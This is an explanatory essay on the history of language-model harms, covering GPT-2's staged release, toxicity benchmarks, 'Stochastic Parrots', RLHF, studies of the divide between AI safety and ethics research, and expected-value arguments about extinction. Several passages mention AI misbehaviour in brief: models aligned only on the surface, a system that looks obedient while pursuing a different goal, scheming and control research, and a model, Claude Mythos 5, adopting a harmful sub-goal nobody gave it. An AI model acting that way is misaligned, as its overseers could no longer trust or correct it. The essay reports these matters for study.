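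OpenAI did not release the full model, out of concern that people would use it to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Those adjectives correspond to disinformation, bias and hate speech. Existential risk is not mentioned in the phrase, but it probably influenced the decision too. By holding back a fairly weak model, OpenAI was practicing for when somebody built a dangerous one. It called the decision an experiment, expected safety concerns to restrict its publishing more in future, and thought the whole field would eventually need rules on what to publish.

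OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The February version had about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, the values that a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version about a quarter of the full size in May, one about half the size in August, and the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI began to call this a "staged release" only in May, so the plan was partly improvised.

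Many AI researchers were scornful. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative and said that some saw nothing special in the model. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular machine-learning library, called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before researchers could examine it, which produced headlines about a robot apocalypse. (A member of EFF's staff had helped write the 2018 report on malicious use.) Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* called OpenAI's decision the first known case of a major laboratory citing safety as a reason to keep its work secret.

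The critics were right that secrecy would not last. In August 2019 two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI had expected this and said it was only buying time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, says the time was for testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt.

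OpenAI used the time to give four universities early access to the model. They studied how credible people found its writing, whether extremists could use it, how biased it was and whether software could detect its output. In Cornell's study, readers rated the full model's articles 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version, so releasing the full model added little danger of that kind. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that a little extra training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on alone.

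OpenAI had found no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused when it released the full model. This suggests that the February warning was exaggerated, though some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The more useful result was that OpenAI had paid people to study bias, extremism and deception in the same model before releasing it.

Staged release worked less well for others. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before publishing the model, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the model on its own servers and selling access so that it could watch for abuse and cut off customers. It did not publish the parameters of another language model until August 2025.

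### How often does a model turn abusive?

In 2020 a team in Seattle measured how often language models produced abuse when nobody had asked for any. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used Jigsaw's Perspective to score the text. Their test had four steps:

1. They took sentences from the copy of GPT-2's training data that Gokaslan and Cohen had assembled, and scored each one for toxicity from 0 to 1. They then picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale.
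2. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt.
3. A language model continued each prompt 25 times, writing up to about 20 words or parts of words each time.
4. Perspective scored the continuations. The model failed on a prompt if at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more.

GPT-3 failed on 87% of the toxic prompts and even on 50% of the non-toxic ones. The tested version of GPT-2 failed on 88% and 48%, respectively. GPT-3 was about 1,500 times larger, so size made almost no difference.

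The 50% figure counts a prompt as a failure if even one of its 25 continuations was toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, about one continuation in 37 would have been toxic. The prompts were also harder than they look. Half of the original sentences were toxic, but fewer than a quarter of the prompts were, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts were the openings of toxic sentences. An ordinary user would have seen less abuse than the 50% figure suggests, but even a low rate matters for a company with millions of users. In *GLaM* (2021), Google researchers ran a version of the test on their own model and thought that one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for most products.

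Gehman and colleagues then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Banning a list of words reduced its failure rate on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%, since text can be toxic without containing a banned word. Further training on non-toxic web pages reduced the rate to 23%. Using a classifier to steer the model's output as it was generated reduced it to 17%, but each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. The team also sampled only ten continuations per prompt with this method, so there were fewer chances for a failure.

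The cause was mostly the training data. OpenAI had collected pages that Reddit users linked to and liked. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents were toxic. At least 272,000 documents came from news sites that fact-checking researchers rated as low or mixed in reliability, and at least 63,000 had appeared on forums that Reddit later banned or restricted. The unreliable news sites also had a higher share of toxic pages. A model trained on this collection was learning from both abuse and disinformation, often from the same page.

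Perspective tended to overrate the toxicity of African American English, so a developer who used it to remove toxic pages from the training data would throw out more text by Black authors. The resulting model might work less well for Black users. A remedy for hate speech could therefore make bias worse, and a researcher who studied only one of the two might never notice.

Developers used the test for years, but its results are now of historical interest because Jigsaw has retrained Perspective and is about to close it. In newer tests, people or other models usually try to provoke abuse, and a language model grades the replies.

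### "Stochastic Parrots"

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked the linguist Emily Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender hadn't, so they wrote a paper with Mitchell and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), published at FAccT, combined existing findings, without new experiments, into a general case against building ever larger models.

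"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" examined whose writing the models learn from. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that at most 15% were women. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users recommended, then selected much of GPT-3's training data for its resemblance to those pages, so Reddit users' tastes influenced both models. Filtering could skew the data further. One widely used dataset left out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. This removed pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people wrote about themselves.

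A model trained on such text would repeat the stereotypes in it, and sometimes the slurs. The title refers to a system that stitches together likely sequences of words "without any reference to meaning". Readers naturally assume that somebody meant a fluent text, and Bender and colleagues thought this made the output dangerous. For instance, an extremist group could fill a recruitment forum with invented members and make a lonely visitor feel surrounded by people who agreed with him.

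Biased, abusive and deceptive text from a machine all lack an author whom a reader could question or hold responsible. Bender and colleagues also raised concerns about the electricity that training uses and the research that goes undone when everyone works on larger models. They recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could document. They did not discuss the danger of machines escaping human control. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru had written years earlier that she was worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers, not about "machines taking over the world".

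The paper's technical pessimism now looks mistaken. Bender and colleagues doubted that larger models were bringing researchers any closer to machines that understand language. People still argue about what "understand" means, but the successors of GPT-3 write working software and solve hard mathematical problems, which few readers of the paper would have predicted. The criticism of the training data has held up better. Companies now filter and select their data much more carefully, but most publish less about their data than OpenAI did about GPT-2's.

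### The dispute at Google

The paper is famous partly because of a dispute at Google before its publication. In late November 2020, a Google executive told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru and Google disagree about what led to this and how her job ended.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' emails. Gebru wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Two months later, Google called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper. Google would not tell her who had objected, and her manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document. She saw this as another case of Google silencing people from marginalised groups.

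Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the company required two weeks to review a paper, but the authors had shared this one a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review. Dean said Google accepted her resignation.

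The two accounts of whether Gebru resigned are closer than they sound. She had offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and promised a more open process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was settled. Google refused and ended her employment immediately, citing another email in which she had told colleagues to stop working on its diversity programmes. Gebru said she had been fired.

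Dean's criticism of the paper is a weak explanation for Google's order to withdraw it. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some of the research on efficiency and bias. Authors normally correct such omissions in revision, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Another Google researcher said the company had only checked his papers for sensitive information, never for the quality of their references. But Google may have been right that the authors broke its rules on timing. Gebru's supporters suspected Google wanted to protect a technology used in its search engine. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why.

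Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of copying confidential files. Her lawyers said she was fired after raising concerns about race and gender. FAccT's organisers removed Google as a sponsor, and one academic turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Many bias researchers came to doubt that anyone on a company's payroll could study its products honestly. These doubts made co-operation with alignment researchers harder, because much of the alignment work on large language models was done inside companies.

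### Twenty-one risks in one list

The next attempt to put the concerns together came from inside such a company. In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google owns, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). It sorts 21 risks into six areas:

- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, including stereotypes, abusive language and models that work less well for some groups.
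- Information hazards, such as revealing somebody's private details.
- Misinformation, where the model gets things wrong and people believe it.
- Malicious uses, such as disinformation campaigns and fraud.
- Harms from conversation, for example when people trust a chatbot because it seems human.
- Automation, access and environmental harms.

Bias and abusive text are both in the first area because both come from training data that contains harmful language and represents some groups more than others. Deliberate disinformation is in the fourth area because it requires a person with bad intentions.

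The paper's author list was a more unusual mix than its contents. It included Abeba Birhane, a prominent critic of biased datasets, alongside Geoffrey Irving and Zachary Kenton, who worked on alignment. Yet none of the six areas is about an AI system that pursues its own goals against people's wishes.

Later lists filled this gap. *The AI risk repository* (2024) collected risks from dozens of earlier classifications. It started from a later version of Weidinger's six areas because they were widely cited and covered most of the common categories. It then added a seventh domain for failures of AI systems themselves, including cases where a system's goals conflict with human ones.

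### Bias and abuse as practice for alignment

Alignment researchers had their own reason to study bias and toxicity. They wanted to learn how to make powerful systems do what people intend, and language models let them test their methods before such systems existed. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and it might answer a question with more questions or an insult because web pages contain both. The model was capable, but it had been trained to do something other than what its users wanted, which is a mild version of the problem Bostrom described.

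*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) came from Anthropic, which Amodei, Clark and other former OpenAI staff had founded earlier that year. It proposed that an aligned assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task, and an honest one gives accurate information and admits uncertainty. Harmlessness covers most of the older concerns about language models, since it means the assistant should not insult people, discriminate against them or help anyone do something dangerous.

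"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" described an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. It chose these words because they were simple, memorable and seemed to capture most of what people want from such a system, but it acknowledged that they were vague and could conflict. If a fraudster asks for a convincing job offer, for example, helping him would harm his victims. The three words don't settle which aim should win, so somebody has to decide. But they let an engineer treat a racist joke and a disobedient machine as failures of the same kind, to be corrected in the same way.

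OpenAI had the best-known early results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using RLHF. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request. A second model learned from these rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

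The contractors liked the result so much that they preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The results on abuse and bias were mixed:

- Told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3 on Gehman and colleagues' prompts.
- Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared.
- Asked for abuse, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.
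- On two tests of bias, it did not significantly improve. One checks whether a model links certain jobs to men or women, and the other whether it finds stereotyped sentences more likely than similar sentences without the stereotype.

The third result follows from the training method, because OpenAI had trained the model to do what users ask, and some users ask for abusive text. A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to propagandists, unless its developers teach it to refuse.

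Toxicity fell and bias did not, plausibly because a contractor judges only a few answers to one request at a time. The contractor can spot a slur in a single answer but often can't spot a bias that way. If a model recommends a man for an engineering job, the recommendation may be sensible, and the problem appears only when somebody compares hundreds of answers about men and women. This kind of human feedback does little to correct patterns that the contractors can't see.

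Anthropic's researchers ran into the same difficulty a month later. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they found that the gender bias of their trained models closely followed that of the models they had started from. They worried that their methods might make a model aligned only "on the surface", with harmful biases remaining underneath. Existential-risk researchers similarly fear that a system might learn to look obedient while pursuing a different goal. A bias that survives training can look like a harmless example to someone who studies alignment, but an applicant can lose a job because of it.

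The choice of contractors also mattered. Those who ranked InstructGPT's answers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The model was therefore trained on what a small group preferred on average, after OpenAI had told them what to look for. Bender and colleagues had asked whose views a model absorbs from the web, and with RLHF the same question applied to the contractors.

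In December 2022 Anthropic described a version of the method that replaced most of the human rankings of answers for harmlessness with a model's ratings, based on a written list of principles. Laboratories have since added many other kinds of training, so the bias results of 2022 are a poor guide to current models.

### One method, different priorities

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with a method that alignment researchers had developed. It used the method partly to reduce the abuse and bias that other researchers had documented. After the release, anyone who wanted to study bias, disinformation or loss of control could test the same system on a public website.

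The researchers still disagreed about what to do with such models. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to consider not building larger ones. OpenAI and Anthropic built larger ones and tried to align them, on the theory that nobody can learn to control powerful systems without practising on them. Both groups welcomed a fall in toxicity, but the laboratories also took it as evidence that they could safely continue, which "Stochastic Parrots" disputed. Few people belonged to both groups, although DeepMind's list of authors was an exception, and in the spring of 2023 the two groups published rival open letters.

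## How separate the researchers are today

People with strong views are the most likely to sign open letters, so rival letters don't prove that two whole fields work apart. Three pairs of researchers have since tried to measure the separation by counting papers. Their headline figures suggest that AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together or discuss each other's ideas. But the figures depend heavily on what each pair counted as safety, and some are weaker evidence than they seem.

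### The two-camp picture

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the familiar picture of two hostile camps is a caricature. In this picture, people in "Ethics" care about harms that are already happening, trace them to social causes, and dismiss talk of very powerful AI as hype. People in "Alignment" are supposed to care about extinction, treat it as a technical problem, believe the hype, and get their moral views from effective altruism.

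Even the usual labels mislead. Häggström objected to "long-term", and "near-term" wrongly suggests that bias will soon go away. Calling only one side "ethics" ignores that longtermism is itself a moral view.

Bristow and colleagues accept that real differences lie behind the caricature. The main one is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. People also differ in their values. Some give priority to the greatest number of people, including future generations, and others to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

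But there are many other disagreements about AI, and they don't all divide people the same way. Somebody can fear extinction and also think AI companies have too much power for a democracy. Both the political left and right include people who take the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Many groups fit neither camp, such as open-source developers, security specialists, and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

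Bristow and two colleagues worried that the caricature could come true. Once people sort themselves into camps, they stereotype each other more easily, and there are fewer people whom both sides trust. Relations already seem to have been bad. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their paper's references to protect individuals, and did not name the people they thanked for commenting on it.

This argument shows that a researcher can hold a mixture of views, but not how many do. If most people who fear extinction also held the rest of the "Alignment" views, dividing researchers into two camps would still be fairly accurate.

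### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller posted in December 2025, uses lists of authors to look for the camps. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from twelve venues, nearly all of them conferences. They kept 6,442 that contained at least one of their keywords and that a language model classified as mainly about safety or ethics.

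Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and mixed if it matched both. They labelled authors in the same way, by adding up the keywords in all of each author's papers, and left out anyone with only one paper.

They then measured homophily, the share of ties that connect two people of the same kind. Suppose ten pairs of researchers have written papers together. Five pairs are both safety researchers, three are both ethics researchers, and two have one of each. Eight of the ten ties are within a field, so homophily is 80%. The figures for the separate fields are lower because a tie between the fields is counted in both fields' figures but only once in the total. Seven ties involve a safety researcher and five of those stay within safety, which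 is 71%. For ethics it is three out of five, or 60%.

In the real network, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. To test whether chance could explain this, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of random network (null models), generating 1,000 of each. For the first kind, they kept the ties and shuffled the labels among the authors. For the second, they kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who the co-authors were. The real network was more divided than chance could plausibly explain. With groups of this size, pairing the pure authors at random would put only about half of the ties within a field.

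The invented example has no mixed authors, but in the real network, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers (51%) were mixed. The headline figure seems to leave out their ties, because the three percentages fit together exactly if only ties between two pure authors count. Leaving these ties out can change homophily a lot. If the example had ten more pairs, each with one mixed and one pure author, homophily would still be 80% without the new ties, but 40% if they counted as ties between different kinds of people.

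So specialists who have published only on safety rarely write with those who have published only on ethics, but about half of the people who publish repeatedly have done some of both. This only partly supports Bristow and colleagues, because a researcher with one paper on AI robustness and another on data privacy would count as mixed, and neither paper need have anything to do with extinction or racial bias.

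Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, which makes the connection look very fragile, but the results behind this claim rank authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authorship between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, and 77.0% when the co-authorship ties were rearranged. Well-connected people lie on most of the short chains in almost any network, much as a few big airports handle most connecting flights. The 88.1% therefore mostly reflects how scientists collaborate and has little to do with safety and ethics.

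The distances between people are also less dramatic. A chain of at most five steps connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, below the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were random. Such a chain connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered as well as separate, perhaps because they write in smaller teams.

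### Who discusses whom

Because researchers can influence each other without writing papers together, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether papers in one field discuss the other. Their ethics sample was all 1,775 papers published since 2018 at FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety had no comparable conference, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

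GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first, engagement, measures how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions or with the tension between the fields. The second, integration, measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high produces four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
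|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 were in coexistence, 59 in bridging and 32 in confrontation.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control depend on AI working much better than it does. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to place the two sets of concerns side by side without discussing the disagreement. For example, one team asked members of the public to deliberate about how a language model should behave, as a method of alignment. The team drew on both fields but hardly engaged with what alignment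 researchers mainly worry about.

The difference in confrontation is based on only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers. FAccT and AIES publish critical essays alongside technical work, which may explain some of the difference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out forum posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing.

The 95.4% figure also makes the separation look worse than it is. A paper is labelled disengaged if it simply doesn't raise the other field's concerns, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal. A researcher who tests whether a ranking program is fair has no particular reason to discuss extinction. Papers that mention the other field only in passing are also labelled disengaged, and they make up about 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers. An ethics paper about RLHF, a method that came from alignment research,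 gets the lowest engagement score unless it also addresses safety researchers' positions.

Without a comparison to other neighbouring fields, it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual. For example, papers on face recognition probably rarely discuss the priorities of people who work on speech.

Scoring papers this way was also difficult. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the papers themselves, including all those that the model had first put in the three rare modes. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and the figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62, partly because they changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them.

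The papers that discussed the other side were milder than the word "confrontation" suggests. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded 1,254 positions in the 163 papers on particular risks and remedies. About 71% were endorsements, 26% were conditional endorsements, and just over 1% were rejections. Nobody checked these labels independently, but they suggest that researchers who discuss the other field seldom deny its risks outright.

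Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that titles and abstracts in the two fields had become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. This could mean that the fields are converging or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, that more researchers in both now write with help from the same chatbots.

### What each field publishes

Safety research has moved into the large general conferences, so the separation should be shrinking if it came from researchers going to different conferences. In Silva and Oduro's 69,290 papers from ten conferences, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 (6.0%) over the same period, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. Over all six years, there were still almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, 4,226 compared with 2,182.

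Seven of the ten conferences cover machine learning or language technology in general, and the other three are devoted to ethics and society. The seven general conferences published 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers, so the two fields share their main conferences.

They mostly bring different subjects there. At two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, nearly half of the ethics papers are about privacy. Governance, public participation and accountability are much more common at FAccT and AIES, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh got all their ethics papers. Their sample therefore comes from the part of the field probably furthest from engineering, which may exaggerate the distance.

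The fields also use different methods. Silva and Oduro recorded what kinds of method and evidence each abstract mentioned, and a paper could have several:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
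| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics papers were about ten times as likely as papers in the other field to study people, but only about one in ten did so, while more than two thirds relied on automated metrics. The typical paper in both fields reports tests on a model, so the fields differ much less than the caricature suggests.

Of the safety papers, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or training for alignment. Only 14 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people in charge. Another 11 tested models for dangerous capabilities. Two were about control (ways to contain a model that may be working against its users), and one was about biological risks. These four subjects dominate public warnings about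 catastrophe, but they accounted for 28 of 2,182 papers, or 1.3%.

This count misses a lot of relevant work. Silva and Oduro counted each paper under only one main subject, so a paper on catching a deceptive model by looking inside it would normally count as interpretability. They also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on these dangers. The investigation of Claude Mythos 5, for example, came from a government institute. Even so, the small number is a good reason not to assume that every safety paper at a conference is about extinction.

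### What counts as a safety paper

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers in both collections. They classed 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27.3% of the safety papers as safety. They put most of the other safety papers under reliability or ordinary machine learning, and 9.6% under ethics.

The difference comes from how they defined safety. Roytburg and Miller counted work on robustness and explainability for all kinds of AI, such as a method that helps an image classifier cope with blurred photographs. Silva and Oduro wanted the meaning AI companies use in their safety policies, so they counted only work on the dangers of highly capable systems. Both definitions are defensible. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of pure safety papers (2,874) and pure ethics papers (2,959), while Silva and Oduro found that ethics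 was nearly twice as large as safety.

For the same reason, the 83.1% doesn't measure how separate people who fear extinction are from people who study bias. Many of the "safety" authors in that network work on ordinary reliability and may have no opinion about superintelligence, and nobody asked any of the authors what they believe.

The divide can disappear if AI safety is defined more broadly. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers published up to 2019 and treated AI ethics as one of three branches of AI safety, alongside technical work and policy. They put fairness and privacy under the technical branch. In their scheme, a paper on biased hiring software counts as safety research, which leaves no separate fields to compare.

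Definitions matter just as much in deciding whether a paper mentions harm. Silva and Oduro report that 77.8% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11.3% of safety abstracts. But they had told the model not to count catastrophic risk by itself, so an abstract that warned only of human extinction would not count as mentioning harm to people.

They used two DeepSeek models to label the papers and another company's model, Gemma, to check a sample. The models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to either field, but less reliably on whether safety or ethics was a main aim (kappa of 0.46). One of the two authors then reviewed 131 disagreements over various labels and chose the original label in 73% of them. This check can't catch papers that the models mislabeled in the same way.

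Errors of this size could not produce the thirteenfold rise in safety's share, and a looser count showed the same trend. But such errors could easily account for safety's overall lead in 2025, which was only 69 papers. At the seven general conferences, the lead was larger, at 1,255 papers to 836, and much less likely to result from errors.

### The missing third strand

All three pairs of researchers sorted papers into safety and ethics, so none can show how separate people who work on disinformation and hate speech are from either group. Silva and Oduro put 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse under ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list detecting misinformation (21 papers) and detecting hate speech (15 papers) among ethics methods. Roytburg and Miller included "disinformation", "deepfakes", "content moderation" and "hate speech" in their ethics keywords.

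Yet their instructions to the language model used a method for making models less likely to generate harmful content as an example of safety research. Silva and Oduro's rules similarly classify work on social bias in language models as ethics, unless it mainly concerns red-teaming, guardrails or tests of harmlessness. A researcher's work on finding racist posts on a social network is therefore likely to count as ethics, while the same researcher's work on stopping a chatbot from writing such posts may well count as safety.

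This makes the content strand look small and divided, but both impressions may be wrong. Many of its researchers publish elsewhere, for example at the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media, which none of the three studies covered. Much of the profession's knowledge has also stayed inside companies, unpublished. People in trust and safety might be close to bias researchers, close to those who red-team language models, or cut off from both. Roytburg and Miller have put their code and data online, so somebody could sort the same papers again with a third category.

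## What counts as evidence, and which harms come first

Counts of papers show that researchers work on different problems. They chose different problems largely because they disagree about what would justify acting. People who worry about extinction mostly reason from models of what could happen, and multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would affect. People who study bias mostly start from documented harm and ask who had the power to prevent it. Trust and safety staff work from reports of abuse and usually take the same approach as people who study bias, though the early forecasts of AI propaganda also relied on models.

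### Multiplying probability by stakes

People who want to start early multiply a 1% chance of extinction by eight billion lives and get 80 million expected deaths. They use this figure to compare choices, not to forecast a death toll, since the calculation assumes that either everyone dies or nobody does. A programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would count for as much as one that was certain to save eight million lives.

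The obvious objection is that nobody measured the 1%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the use of such figures "pseudo-quantification" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published by AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Neither method works for extinction by AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement and vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the typical forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly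 narrowed the gap. A 3% chance implies 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance implies about 30 million.

The usual reply is that ignoring the risk also means assuming a probability for it. Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the risk by a tenth, and the world is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, which is roughly the figure American regulators use. The programme is worth its cost if it prevents 1,000 expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, it does so if the risk is at least one in 800,000. Anyone who rejects it as too expensive is assuming that the risk is lower than that, or that the programme would not work as promised.

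The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets. Nobody has measured the "tenth" either, and people who doubt it can accept a fairly high risk and still refuse to pay. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he could not yet see how to work on the problem productively. A policy could even make matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor thought some proposed restrictions on AI were likely to do. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts were so unreliable. He thought the uncertainty favoured neither restricting AI nor leaving it alone.

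Governments also have to ignore most imaginable disasters, such as the alien invasion that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, so enormous stakes alone are not enough to justify treating AI differently. That requires some evidence, and some exists. Large companies are trying to build the machines in question, and Claude Mythos 5 adopted a harmful sub-goal that nobody had given it. This evidence makes a figure below one in 800,000 hard to defend, though it does not show that the risk is 1%.

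### Starting from people who were harmed

Obermeyer's team counted the illnesses of patients whom a hospital program had passed over, and traced the error to the developers' decision to predict costs. Findings of this kind identify victims, a cause and an institution that can fix the problem. They also show who held power, since the developers chose what to predict and the hospitals bought the software, while the patients never saw their scores.

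The same question about power is useful when a company warns of extinction. Firms that build advanced AI also advise governments on which of its dangers matter most, and they have a stake in the answer. Their warnings may still be true, but governments should check them as carefully as they check a drug company's claims about its own medicine.

The weakness of this approach is that it detects harm only after it happens, and only if somebody kept records. St George's used its admissions program for four years before anyone reported it. A government that waited for documented victims would treat every risk of extinction as zero. Most people are less strict and accept that forecasts justify action on climate change, whose worst effects are still to come. But climate models rest on measured physics and have predicted later warming fairly well, whereas nobody has been able to test a model of AI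 takeover in that way.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Researchers often describe this disagreement as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these labels mix up four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. Applied to some of the harms discussed so far, the four dimensions give roughly this:

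| Harm | AI it requires | When the effects fall | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Existing | Now and over a career | Well documented | Many people, with limited harm to most |
| Fake intimate images | Existing | Mostly now | Well documented | Severe for each victim |
| A surveillance state that lasts for centuries | Existing or somewhat better | Mostly in the far future | Speculative | A country or the whole world |
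| Loss of control to a superintelligence | Far more advanced | From whenever it happens, permanently | Speculative | Everyone |

The usual division of AI harms into near-term and long-term works poorly for the surveillance state, which needs near-term technology but has long-term effects. Each camp can assume that the problem belongs to the other. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the lasting effects of current and slightly more advanced AI. They asked, for example, whether current systems could make inequality irreversible.

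The labels also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on this timing. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start working on the problem already.

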